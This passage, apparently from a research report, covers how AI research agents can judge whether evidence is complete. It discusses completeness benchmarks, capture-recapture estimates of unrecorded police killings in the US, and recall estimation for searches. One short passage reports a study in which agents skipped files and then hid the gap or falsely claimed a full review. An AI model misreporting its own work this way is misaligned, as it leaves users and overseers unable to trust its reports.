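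The questions concern academic records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules, and catalogues. The second version is partial in half of the pairs and complete but for the wrong scope in the rest. Some versions say outright that a list is complete, some paraphrase this, and some only imply it through the type of source. Others mention a complete source without establishing that the list shown comes from it.

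A model can make two kinds of error. Over-closure means answering "no" when the evidence does not cover the whole question, and under-closure means answering "unknown" when complete evidence justifies "no". The pairs make it hard to score well by favouring one answer. A model that always answers "unknown" gets half the questions right but gets no pair entirely right.

Min and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B with seven prompts. The table gives percentages for the three models in that order.

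| Prompt | Over-closure | Under-closure | Pairs with both members right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37 / 41 / 76 | 22 / 12 / 1 | 43 / 48 / 23 |
| Rule stated | 27 / 13 / 45 | 13 / 20 / 5 | 60 / 67 / 51 |
| Rule, then step-by-step reasoning | 28 / 12 / 25 | 4 / 8 / 5 | 68 / 80 / 71 |
| Rule, "unknown" if uncertain | 13 / 12 / 31 | 31 / 22 / 7 | 57 / 66 / 62 |
| Rule, then a second look | 9 / 17 / 52 | 42 / 13 / 2 | 49 / 70 / 47 |
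| Certificate | 20 / 13 / 56 | 14 / 11 / 2 | 66 / 76 / 43 |
| Certificate with step-by-step reasoning | 25 / 18 / 40 | 4 / 7 / 2 | 72 / 76 / 58 |

Without the rule, all three models answered "no" too readily. Gemma got 23% of the pairs right, slightly fewer than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer. Stating the rule helped every model, and also asking for step-by-step reasoning helped them further. Even the best result in the table has one pair in five wrong.

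Telling the models to answer "unknown" when uncertain was less useful. Compared with the rule alone, it cut Qwen's over-closure by 14 percentage points but raised its under-closure by 17, and it hardly changed Haiku's results. Only Gemma, which had been answering "no" far too often, improved overall. The instruction makes a model more cautious about both complete and incomplete lists, so it helps only if the model was too confident.

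Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen 9 points more accurate on complete evidence but 11 points less accurate on evidence that was complete for the wrong scope.

The models did worst when only the type of source implied that the evidence was partial. With the first three prompts in the table and the plain certificate, they were right on 82% to 100% of the implicitly complete versions but on only 0% to 28% of the implicitly partial ones. They usually treated an "activity feed" or a "briefing summary" as a full list. "Unknown" could be a defensible answer for a master index, since a real one might have gaps, but treating a highlights digest as complete is an error because a digest leaves things out by design. These errors matter for research agents because much of what institutions publish is selective, including news pages and the highlights in annual reports, and institutions seldom label it as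 such.

The certificate prompt helps to locate the errors. The model fills in three fields: the scope of the question, what the evidence covers and how completely, and a verdict on whether that coverage is complete for the question. A fixed rule then turns the verdict into an answer of "no" or "unknown". In the wrong certificates, the first mistake was in the description of the evidence in 45% to 72% of cases, depending on the model, and in the scope of the question in about a quarter. The rest, from 1% for Gemma to 31% for Haiku, had only the verdict wrong. This suggests that these models find it harder to recognize what a source covers than to compare that coverage with the question, although what a model writes in the fields may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

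The other part of CROWN-QA consists of 533 sets of three extracts from real documents, either conference proceedings in computational linguistics or US drug labels. One question is whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees the whole section, one complete subsection, or the label's highlights, none of which contains the phrase.

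On the proceedings, the certificate worked well for Qwen, which was right on 93% of complete extracts, 100% of extracts complete for a narrower scope, and 92% of partial extracts. Haiku scored 96% and 100% on the first two kinds but 12% on partial extracts, and Gemma scored 100%, 99% and 2%. When the prompt stated only the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, although the same prompt had improved its results on the synthetic pairs. Developers should therefore test a prompt on the kind of document the agent will read.

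### Do stronger models do better?

The three models in CROWN-QA are small or mid-sized. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested six models, some much larger, on a more formal version of the problem. The prompt specifies which kinds of fact are complete, so the model only has to apply that information. In one example, a program may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed but doesn't mention approval. Each of the 320 scenarios comes in three versions, with an open-world rule, a closed-world rule and a local rule that treats only listed kinds of fact as complete.

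Under the local rule, four of the six models were right every time the correct answer was "unknown". They did much worse when the record was complete for the relevant kind of fact and the correct answer was "no". Llama 4 Scout was right in 5% of these cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 62%, while Llama 4 Maverick reached 99.7%. Each developer's larger model beat its smaller one. But Maverick, released in 2025, also beat the newer DeepSeek model, so general capability doesn't fully explain the results.

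Most of these errors are under-closure, whereas the models in CROWN-QA mainly over-closed. This may be because models more readily assume that information is complete when it appears in an ordinary list than when the prompt looks like a logic puzzle. But the two benchmarks tested different models, which could also explain the difference.

Under-closure, or treating a complete record as incomplete, wastes effort. When the models had to choose an action instead of a truth value, five of the six asked for more information in 21% to 46% of the cases where the record had already settled the answer as "no". A research agent that did the same would keep searching after reading a complete register.

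*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test of the newest models. Agents received requests such as cancelling the flight reservation of a customer named Sophia Silva. Two reservations matched, and the experimenters varied what the search tool revealed about the second one. An agent that cancels the first without asking is treating it as the only match.

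| What the search tool returned | Runs in which Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra acted |
|---|---|
| One reservation, with no sign of another | 93–100% |
| One reservation, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 38–81% |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 3–14% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 0% |
| Both reservations | 0% |

The models are hardly at fault in the first row, because the shortened search had much the same description as the full one. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if an agent can't tell from anything it can read whether there is one matching record or two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases, however cautious it is. The models improve on earlier ones in their use of warnings. The earlier models acted in an average of 79% of runs with or without the note.

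This experiment is about actions, but an agent that answers "no" after reading a shortened list makes the same assumption. Strong models may well handle such lists correctly if something signals that they are incomplete. But in Zhao and colleagues' sample of general-purpose lookup tools, about two in five of those that cap their results gave no count, notice or other sign that more records exist.

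An agent may also have read only part of a complete record. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) found that the coding agents in its logs never requested the next part of a shortened response. For the containment rule, S(E) should therefore be the scope of what the agent has read. The evidence for that scope should come from the log, because the agent's own account is unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that agents left files unopened in 68% of reviews and that 80% of the resulting reports hid the gap or claimed a full review.

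### Signs of completeness that an agent can check

Official records seldom state formally how complete they are, so an agent usually has to infer this from clues. A legal duty to report is a good clue, particularly if breaking it has consequences. In Norway, a grant of state aid is valid only if it is published in the register, so both the authority and the firm have a reason to make sure it is published. A poorly enforced duty, like the one to register clinical trials in the United States, is much weaker evidence.

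The agent should then look for thresholds and exemptions, and check which ones applied on the date in question. These may affect both what the register holds and what a search can find. Ireland's Department of Enterprise notes that when an individual receives a small amount of aid, the public EU register will blur either their name or their identification number. A search by name could therefore miss an award that is in the register.

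A record cannot rule out events that happened after its last update. Recent events may also be missing because of delays in entering them. Authorities have 20 working days to enter small aid in the EU register, according to Service public de Wallonie's *Entering data on de minimis aid in the European register*, so a missing entry is weak evidence that no award was made last week, even if every authority meets the deadline. The agent also needs to know when the data itself was last updated. The page describing Norway's state aid register was last updated on 9 January 2026, but that date does not show when an award was last added to the register.

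A more direct check, suggested by Razniewski and colleagues, is to compare the number of entries with a total published elsewhere, such as the number of people who have won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Amounts can also show what kind of entry is missing. Suppose a register lists 46 grants worth €9.1 million, while the funder's annual report gives 52 grants worth €9.4 million. The six missing grants average €50,000, which suggests that the register leaves out small ones. If the totals agree, the agent should check whether the annual report took its figures from the register, because then both would omit the same grants. The counts can also match because the register contains a duplicate entry that offsets a missing one.

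When no total is available, combining several weaker clues can help. The survey describes a method that predicts whether a database has all the values of a property for a given person, using clues such as whether the number of values has stopped changing between editions. On a combined measure of precision and recall, it did well on every property tested except spouses, which was one of ten. Some of the other nine were easy, such as place of birth, where one value is always enough. Spouses are harder because a database that lists one marriage may lack another. The same problem arises with an institute's past directors, because a list of several names can look complete when one is missing.

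Numbering can expose a gap in the middle of a series. If an institute has posted the minutes of board meetings 41, 42 and 44, the agent can look for the minutes of meeting 43, although the institute may have cancelled that meeting. Unbroken numbering doesn't rule out newer minutes that the institute hasn't posted, or an unnumbered meeting at which the board discussed the director. Section numbers can also confirm that an extract is complete. In the atropine example, the text runs from the heading of section 5 to the heading of section 6, so it includes the entire warnings section.

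## How much do official records miss, and how can comparing lists show it?

When there is no published total to check a register against, a second list of the same kind of event can help estimate one. The overlap between the two lists indicates what share of events each tends to include, and therefore how many are missing from both. Deaths caused by police in the United States are the best-documented example, because researchers have matched official records to lists compiled from news reports.

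### From overlap to a total

Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. Suppose a biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A second catch of 50 fish includes 10 with marks, or one in five. If the marked fish have mixed with the rest, the 100 marked fish are about one in five of all the fish, so the lake holds about 500.

With two lists of deaths, a name on the first list serves as the mark. Let N be the unknown total. Let n₁₁ be the number of deaths on both lists, n₁₀ the number on the first list only, n₀₁ the number on the second only, and n₀₀ the number on neither. The first list's coverage is its length divided by N. Nobody knows N, but anyone can check what share of the second list's deaths are also on the first. If being on one list makes a death no more or less likely to be on the other, the two shares should be about equal:

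(n₁₁ + n₁₀) / N = n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₀₁)

Solving for N gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, which is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by their overlap:

N = (n₁₁ + n₁₀) × (n₁₁ + n₀₁) / n₁₁

Subtracting the three known counts leaves the number of deaths on neither list:

n₀₀ = n₁₀ × n₀₁ / n₁₁

In *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, Lum and Ball (2015) derive the same formula from the multiplication rule for independent events. If the lists are independent, the probability that a death is on both is the product of its probabilities of being on each.

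### Police deaths in 2015

*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to deaths in 2015. The official source was the National Vital Statistics System, the federal record of deaths based on death certificates. The other source was The Counted, a database that *The Guardian* kept in 2015 and 2016. *Guardian* staff searched the web for local news reports and took tips from the public. Local news reports confirmed all but five of the deaths in the database, and *The Guardian* found those five through its own reporting.

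| | In official statistics | Not in official statistics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In The Counted | 487 | 599 | 1,086 |
| Not in The Counted | 36 | 44 (estimated) | 80 |
| Total | 523 | 643 | 1,166 |

The estimate of 44 is 599 × 36 / 487. The official statistics therefore covered 44.9% of the deaths and The Counted covered 93.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the total is 1,153 to 1,184, but it accounts only for chance, not for any failure of the method's assumptions.

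Most of the deaths that the official statistics missed were in the federal record under the wrong heading. A coroner or medical examiner describes the cause of death on the certificate, and the National Center for Health Statistics codes the description. One group of codes, "legal intervention", covers injuries inflicted by police in the course of their work. If the certificate doesn't mention the police, the death usually gets another code. Feldman and colleagues found individual records for 991 of the deaths in The Counted, and 547 of them had no legal intervention code. In 471 cases the recorded main cause was assault, as if a civilian had killed the person.

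Some kinds of death were much more likely to be misclassified. The official statistics missed 53% of fatal shootings but 86% of deaths by other means. Of 46 deaths after the use of a Taser, only six had the right code. The others were recorded as assaults, accidents, heart or lung disease, mental disorders, or deaths of undetermined or missing cause. Feldman and colleagues suggest that coroners and medical examiners don't agree on how to report such cases.

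The share of deaths missed also varied by state, from 18% to 100% (in Oklahoma) among states with at least ten matched deaths. It was 38% in the richest fifth of counties and 58% to 63% in the other four fifths. Richer counties may train their death investigators better or have a more open political culture, but the study tested neither explanation. The official statistics missed 61% of deaths of Black people and 52% of deaths of white people, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for location and other factors.

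### Two official programmes compared

*Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment* (Banks, Couzens and colleagues, 2015), written for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, had earlier compared two official lists using data from 2003 to 2009 and 2011. The Bureau, which is the US Justice Department's statistical agency, ran one of them, the Arrest-Related Deaths programme, which relied on a coordinator in each state. The other was the Supplementary Homicide Reports, which police agencies send voluntarily to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

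The lists had 1,681 killings in common. Another 1,939 were only in the Bureau's programme, and 1,704 were only in the FBI's. Banks and colleagues estimated that 2,103 more were in neither, making 7,427 in all. By that estimate, the Bureau's programme recorded 49% of the killings and the FBI's recorded 46%, while 28% were in neither.

These figures assume that police agencies absent from both lists killed nobody. An alternative estimate assumes that the missing agencies had as many killings, on average, as those that reported. This raises the total to 9,937 and cuts the Bureau's coverage to 36%. The true figures are probably in between, because agencies on neither list probably resemble those on just one, which averaged 1.5 killings, more than those on both, which averaged 5.2.

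The Bureau's coverage improved after it began searching the web for cases in 2009. Banks, Couzens and Planty, in *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, put coverage at 69% for 2011, or 59% if the missing agencies resembled the others. The programme recorded 689 killings that year, up from an average of 406 before the web searches began. By 2011, 26 states were relying solely on the media to identify deaths for the programme, which shows that much of an official source's coverage can come from the press.

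### What the estimate assumes

The two lists must describe the same closed population, meaning a fixed set of events with the same definition, place and period. The Counted originally had 1,146 deaths for 2015, and Feldman and colleagues removed 60 that did not fit the official definition. The 60 included 27 people struck by vehicles and 23 who died in custody without clear evidence that police had caused the death. Keeping all 60 would have raised the estimated total to 1,231, because the official list could not have contained them under the right heading.

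Researchers must also match records correctly. A missed match counts one death as two and shrinks the overlap, which makes the estimated total too high. In the 2015 data, ten missed matches would have raised the estimate from 1,166 to 1,191. False matches make the estimate too low.

Feldman and colleagues could match names and birth years but still found no individual record for 95 of the 1,086 deaths. They assumed the official statistics had coded these deaths correctly as often as the others, so they added 43 of them to the overlap. If none of the 95 had the right code, the overlap would fall to 444 and the estimated total would rise to 1,279. The Counted's coverage would then be 85% instead of 93%. This is an extreme case, but it shows the estimate is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests.

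Banks and colleagues had no names to match, so they required records to share the same police agency, sex and year, then scored pairs by date, age and ethnicity. Because the scores left some matches uncertain, a program repeated the matching 1,000 times with random choices. The coverage estimates varied by less than two percentage points across these runs. However, repeating the matching could not correct errors in the agency code, because a wrong code would rule out a true match every time.

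Each list should be equally likely to include every death, or at least the lists should not tend to miss the same kinds of deaths. Suppose police cause 900 deaths by shooting and 100 by other means. The press list includes 95% of the shootings and half of the other deaths, while the official list includes 47% and 14%. Even if the lists are independent within each group, the formula estimates that 34 deaths are on neither list, when the true number is 67. Both lists are more likely to include shootings than other deaths, so their overlap makes them look more complete than they are.

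Applying the formula to each group separately and adding the results would give the right answer. Banks and colleagues did this by age and ethnicity, but Feldman and colleagues divided their data only into quarters of the year, so their estimate could still be too low if news reports, like official statistics, miss more deaths by other means. The formula works if just one of the lists gives every death an equal chance of being included, even if the two lists differ in coverage.

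### When the lists are not independent

List dependence means that a case on one list is more likely or less likely to appear on another. The dependence is positive when both lists use the same informants or are more likely to include prominent victims, and negative when, for example, their compilers work in different regions. In the 2015 comparison, journalists rely on police press releases and death investigators rely on police reports, so a department that withholds information could keep a death off both lists.

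The odds ratio measures the strength of this link. It is the odds that a death on the second list is also on the first, divided by the same odds for a death that is not on the second:

odds ratio = (n₁₁ / n₀₁) / (n₁₀ / n₀₀)

Rearranging gives a corrected version of the estimate:

n₀₀ = odds ratio × n₁₀ × n₀₁ / n₁₁

With independent lists the odds ratio is 1 and the original formula returns. With positive dependence it is above 1, so the original formula gives too few deaths on neither list and too low a total. The same correction affects the two studies very differently:

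| Odds ratio | 2015: on neither list | 2015: total | 2003–09 and 2011: on neither list | 2003–09 and 2011: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 1,144 | 983 | 6,307 |
| 1 (independent) | 44 | 1,166 | 1,966 | 7,290 |
| 2.5 | 111 | 1,233 | 4,914 | 10,238 |
| 5 | 221 | 1,343 | 9,828 | 15,152 |

An odds ratio of 2.5 raises the total by 6% for 2015 but by 40% for the earlier years. The 2015 estimate changes less because The Counted contained nearly everything on the official list, which left few deaths for the formula to infer. (The independent total of 7,290 is slightly below the Bureau's 7,427 because the Bureau applied the formula to separate groups.)

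Two lists are not enough to calculate the odds ratio between them, because they provide only three of the four counts it depends on. The fourth is the number of cases on neither list. Three lists provide seven counts, which are enough to estimate the dependence between each pair, assuming there is no further dependence among all three.

Lum and Ball, then both at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, therefore borrowed odds ratios from studies that used at least three lists of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria. In each country, between 68% and 93% of the pairs of lists were positively dependent. Applying the borrowed ratios to the Bureau's data raised the estimate from 7,427 killings to about 10,000, and the share on neither list from 28% to 47%. The new estimate implies an odds ratio of about 2.4.

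Banks and colleagues argued in March 2015 that dependence between the lists could be positive or negative and would contribute little bias overall. In October they acknowledged that some state coordinators used the same reporting channels as the FBI's list. This supports Ball and Lum (2015), who argued in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* that the Bureau of Justice Statistics' main estimate was a bare minimum. The size of their correction is less certain, because it assumes that record-keeping in the United States resembles that in countries at war. The closest comparison is the Colombian data, which include one list from the national police and another from media and non-governmental reports.

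Their total works out to 1,250 killings a year. Feldman and colleagues first reported it as 1,500 and later published a correction. The 1,250 figure leaves out agencies that reported nothing, yet it is higher than the 1,166 estimated for 2015 from much fuller lists. The number of killings may have changed between the two periods, or the borrowed ratios may be too high. Missed matches in the Bureau's data, which lacked names, could also have inflated its total.

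Feldman and colleagues also tested how much dependence between the lists would change their result. Using a value of 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, an odds ratio of about 2.5, they got 1,233 deaths, with coverage of 88.1% for The Counted and 42.4% for the official statistics. They called 1,233 the maximum plausible number and attributed the 0.93 to Lum and Ball's data on Syria. But in Lum and Ball's paper, 0.93 is the share of list pairs from Kosovo that were positively dependent, not the strength of that dependence. By coincidence, it is close to the typical strength implied by Lum and Ball's correction. So 1,233 is better read as a moderate correction than as a maximum, though even an odds ratio of 5 would leave The Counted's coverage at 81%.

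Independence fails most severely when two lists draw on the same sources. Feldman and colleagues cite earlier research that found nearly identical cases in several databases based on news reports. If two such databases each had 1,080 deaths and shared 1,070 of them, the formula would give a total of 1,090, implying that almost nothing was missing, but the overlap would show only that both compilers had read the same news. Estimates that compare several AI agents' searches, or count repeated sightings of the same item, have the same problem.

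### Deaths that leave no trace

The estimate of 1,166 includes 44 deaths that either list could have caught but both happened to miss. It leaves out deaths that had no chance of appearing on either list. If police had caused another 200 deaths in 2015 that no journalist heard of and no death certificate linked to the police, all three counts and the estimate would be the same.

Such deaths are most likely where the police control the evidence. *Policing Police Violence* (Poblete-Cazenave, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Lee Humphreys, who died in custody in San Joaquin County, California, in 2008. The initial report classified the death as an accident and gave the cause as a brain injury from a collision. Evidence disclosed later showed that officers had used a Taser on him 31 times in seven minutes, and the official finding changed to homicide. Without that disclosure, the compilers of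 an official list or a press list would have had no reason to include the death. A third list might have missed it too, if its compilers had relied on the initial report.

The press may also miss deaths in rural areas because fewer reporters work there and some local papers are not online. Feldman and colleagues could not test this, since they had no individual details of the 36 deaths that appeared only in the official statistics. The formula estimates how many deaths are missing but does not identify them, so an agent cannot use it to determine whether police caused a particular death.

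### Official collection in 2025 and 2026

The United States still has no complete official count of police use of force. The FBI's National Use-of-Force Data Collection began in 2019 and is voluntary. According to USAFacts' *What FBI data says about law enforcement use-of-force*, participating agencies employed 80% of police officers in 2024 and 78% in 2025. The FBI had still not released incident totals. It says unrestricted publication requires 80% participation and a nonresponse rate of at most 30%.

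The FBI's 78% "coverage rate" is a share of officers, not incidents. Only 12,035 of 19,277 agencies (62%) contributed data. If an agent misread the rate as the share of deaths recorded, it could not correct that error by searching the FBI's website.

Official records miss deaths even when the law requires states to report them. A 2013 law requires states that receive Justice Department funds to report deaths in custody, including deaths during arrest. Sykes, Chavez and Strong (2025), in *Death and disappearance*, cite a Senate subcommittee's finding that at least 990 deaths in custody went unreported in 2021, partly because the department had failed to implement the law. That figure includes deaths in jails and prisons from any cause, so it is not an estimate of unreported police killings.

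Press-based lists remain the fullest source, but their counts differ and they can stop being updated. *The Washington Post* stopped updating its database of fatal police shootings in 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Fatal police violence may have declined for the first time in years*. For that year, Campaign Zero's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) counted at least 1,314 people killed by police, while Police Data Archive's *2025 Police Violence Report* reported more than 1,200. An agent should check whether the two lists define a police killing the same way before treating such a difference as evidence of missing cases.

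### Why one percentage can mislead

The FBI's older homicide reports show how much coverage can depend on who does the reporting. Poblete-Cazenave matched them to more than 24,000 police killings from 2000 to 2024, taken from two databases that draw heavily on news reports. The FBI had recorded about 34% as police killings and 7% under another label, and 60% were missing.

In nearly 150 counties the sheriff is also the coroner, and so certifies deaths that the sheriff's own deputies may have caused. Poblete-Cazenave compared police killings on either side of these counties' borders and found that those on the sheriff-coroner side were 15 to 19 percentage points less likely to be reported to the FBI as such. Simple averages would have suggested the opposite, since sheriff-coroner counties reported 45% of killings, compared with 35% in counties where police cannot certify deaths. The border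 comparison is more informative because the two groups of counties differ in many other ways.

Researchers disagree about why these killings are missing from official records. Poblete-Cazenave concludes that agencies mostly file no report. *Strategic Bureaucratic Opacity* (2023), which compared adjacent counties, found that agencies most often relabel the death as a homicide in undetermined circumstances. An AI agent could find a relabelled death by searching under other headings, but would need another source for a death that no agency reported.

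Differences in coverage also change what silence is worth. Suppose an agent thinks it 50% likely that police caused a particular death in 2015, and finds that the official statistics don't attribute it to them. If the statistics never wrongly blame the police, the belief that police did not cause the death rises as follows:

| What the agent knows about the death | Official coverage of such police deaths | Belief that police did not cause it |
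|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 45% | 64% |
| It was a shooting | 47% | 65% |
| It did not involve a firearm | 14% | 54% |
| It was in one of the richest fifth of counties | 62% | 72% |
| It was in Oklahoma | 0% | 50% |

An agent should therefore use the coverage figure for the kind of case it is investigating. For a Taser death, or any death in Oklahoma, the overall figure of 45% would make the lack of an official record look like useful evidence when it is weak evidence or none at all.

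A list's completeness can also vary by year. The Counted's 93% applies only to 2015, when police killings were receiving intense press attention. *An Examination of Supplementary Homicide Reports and Fatal Encounters Data* (Dirlam, 2025) found that Fatal Encounters, a press-based database that goes back to 2000, is less complete for the early 2000s than for the early 2010s. The lack of an entry there is therefore weaker evidence against a reported death from 2002 than against one from 2012.

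## How can an agent estimate what its own search has missed?

An agent's list of found facts is also incomplete, and the agent can estimate its recall much as researchers estimate the coverage of a register. The easiest check needs only a few facts from elsewhere. Other methods need a published total, a log of how often the agent came across each fact, or several agents and a person to judge what they passed over.

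### Searching for facts already known

In a known-item check, the agent collects facts that its search ought to find and counts how many it does find. The share it finds is the relative recall. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* describes how medical researchers use this measure. One team was designing search filters for studies on diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Its known items were the studies included in 16 published reviews, which covered more journals and years than the team could have searched by hand.

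*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a literature survey, checks its own search against the reference lists of the two most similar surveys. The search had found 79 of the 83 relevant papers in those lists, a relative recall of 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 98%. The share of all relevant papers that it found may be lower, because obscure papers it missed may also be missing from the earlier surveys.

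An agent can estimate how much its search misses by checking how many relevant items it already knows about appear in the results. It will usually have only a few such items. If the search finds 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the share of relevant items it finds runs from 49% to 94%, so a small check can reveal a bad search but can't confirm a good one.

For the question about the institute's director, the known items can be past departures at other institutes. The agent can take ten from court files and search the institutes' websites for each. The share it finds estimates m, the chance of seeing a mention if the director had left. This measurement replaces the separate guesses for each link in the chain. If the agent finds three of the ten, the interval for m is 11% to 60%, and finding no mention of the director leaving raises a 50% belief that the director has stayed to between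 53% and 72%. The guesses gave almost the same range, 53% to 70%. If the agent finds nine out of thirty, the range for that belief narrows to between 55% and 66%.

The known items must come from outside the search being tested. Famous cases are easy to find, so they make any search look good. Departures that ended in court probably make this search look worse than it is.

When a search misses a known item, the agent can open the page directly and see whether its query used the wrong word or the search tool doesn't index the page. After changing the query, it needs new items for the next test, because it fitted the new query to the old ones.

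In *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed published systematic reviews and their protocols and found that few tested how many relevant papers their searches missed. Agents need such tests more. The benchmark *TaxoBench* (2026) compares the papers agents find with those experts cited. The best of seven deep research agents found 21% of the papers the experts cited. Three newer agents found at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers, a smaller share of which were relevant. Experts choose what to cite, and some of the other papers the agents listed may have been just as good. Still, an agent that hasn't tested its search has little reason to assume that it found most of what exists.

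### Comparing with an outside total

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, used to maintain a dataset of over 500 GPU clusters, large installations of the chips used to train and run AI models. Its staff compiled the dataset much as a research agent might. They ran Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer", had the language model GPT-4o pick out cluster names, added public lists, and looked up each candidate by hand. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that the dataset covered 10–20% of the world's GPU clusters by computing power in early 2025.

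Nobody had a full list of clusters to compare the dataset with, but there were public estimates of how many chips manufacturers had made and how many the largest companies owned. For example, according to public reports, Meta had 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the dataset contained about 149,000 of them, or 43%.

| Computing chips | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Owned by Meta | 43% |
| Owned by Microsoft | 20% |
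| Owned by Amazon's cloud division | 10% |
| Owned by Apple | 0% |
| Nvidia H100s, all owners | 20–37% |
| Google's own TPU chips | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips designed for sale in China | about 2% |

The range for H100s is wide because estimates of production ran from 2.5 million to 4.5 million. The rows differ partly because Nvidia wants customers to hear about successful projects, while Google mostly uses its TPUs in its own data centres and has little reason to announce more than a few.

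Epoch AI called the overall distribution "broadly representative", but its coverage of Apple is 0%, so the absence of an Apple cluster from the data is no evidence that Apple doesn't have one.

The group has since deprecated the dataset, which relied mainly on company disclosures and media reports. It now points users to a successor that tracks AI data centres using satellite images and construction permits. At its launch in November 2025, the successor covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at 44% across 86 sites. The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is 46% as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

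The total behind that estimate comes from Epoch AI's own database of chip sales. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, that database uses financial reports and analysts' estimates, so the total is uncertain too. The 46% is a share of computing power. Because Epoch AI mostly looks for the biggest sites first, it has probably found a smaller share of sites. An agent should therefore infer more from the absence of a giant data centre than from the absence of a small one.

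### Counting repeated sightings

When there is no outside total to compare against, the agent can use its own log to count how many times each relevant fact has appeared in its sources. If nearly every fact has appeared several times, few are probably left to find. If many have appeared only once, the agent has probably missed others.

The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a number. Let n be the number of sightings and f₁ the number of facts seen exactly once:

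chance that the next sighting is of a new fact ≈ f₁ / n

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, point out that this estimate amounts to leaving out one observation at a time. For example, an agent might have 60 sightings of 30 facts, with 12 facts seen once, 6 seen twice and 12 seen three times. If any one sighting had come last, it would have been new only if its fact appeared nowhere else in the log. That is true of 12 of the 60 sightings, so the estimated chance that the next sighting is new is 20%.

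The Chao1 estimate, which ecologists use to count species, gives a lower bound on the total number of facts. Let S be the number of facts seen so far and f₂ the number seen exactly twice:

total ≥ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example this gives 30 + 144/12 = 42 facts in total, so the agent has missed an estimated minimum of 12. The formula can be derived by assuming that all facts are equally easy to find. The ratio of unseen facts to facts seen once is then about f₁ / (2f₂), which is 1 here, so there should be about as many unseen facts as the 12 seen once. In practice some facts are harder to find than others, and those are the most likely to be missing, so the true total is usually higher than 42. But chance can also make the estimated minimum too high.

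The 20% is a share of future sightings, while the 12 missing facts are 29% of the 42 facts. Missing facts tend to be rare, so they account for a smaller share of sightings than of facts. If 12 unseen facts share 20% of future sightings, each accounts for about 1.7%, compared with an average of 2.7% for the 30 facts already seen. An agent could have seen the facts behind 95% of all sightings and still lack most of the facts, if the remaining ones are very rare. To estimate recall, the agent should use the Chao1 figure, which puts recall at no more than about 30/42, or 71%.

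With only 60 sightings, the agent should treat the Good–Turing estimate of 20% as a rough figure. McCabe and Huang cite a result showing that the estimate's typical error at that sample size is at least about 10 percentage points in the worst case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an upper bound on the error that holds for any mix of common and rare facts. At 95% confidence, the bound is 67 points with 60 sightings, and the agent would need about 2,600 sightings to bring it down to 10. The actual error will usually be much smaller than this bound.

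### Why search results are a poor sample

Both formulas assume that each sighting is an independent random draw, but search results aren't random, because the engine ranks them. If an agent runs much the same query ten times, it gets much the same top pages each time. Every fact on those pages then has ten sightings and none has just one, so the Good–Turing estimate falls to zero, even though the agent has never looked at the fiftieth result. Reprints of a single news agency story have the same effect.

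Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025) apply species-estimation formulas to logs of business events in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*. They warn that a small sample, even a random one, can look complete because it contains nothing seen exactly once. They also note that errors raise the estimate of what is missing, because a false record that occurs only once looks like a rare fact to Chao1. An agent can inflate the estimate in a similar way by counting "the director resigned" and "the institute's head stepped down" as two facts. For this reason, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which groups model outputs by the words they share, treats its estimates of what is still unseen as upper bounds.

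An agent can reduce these problems by varying its queries, counting reprints as one sighting, and merging different wordings of the same fact. But like the two-list estimate, the resulting estimate leaves out anything the search could never have found.

### An audit of repeated queries

*Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested these estimates on language models. Żatuchin sent 50 questions, such as "What is the best CRM for small businesses?", to six AI systems 15 times each and recorded which organizations the 4,500 answers mentioned. Five of the systems ran without a search tool, so the study mainly measures what models produce when asked repeatedly.

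Ten of the 15 answers typically contained 93% to 95% of the organizations mentioned across all 15, but the system might mention others that none of the 15 included. For each of the five systems without search, at least 43 of the 50 questions still had an organization that only one of the 15 answers mentioned.

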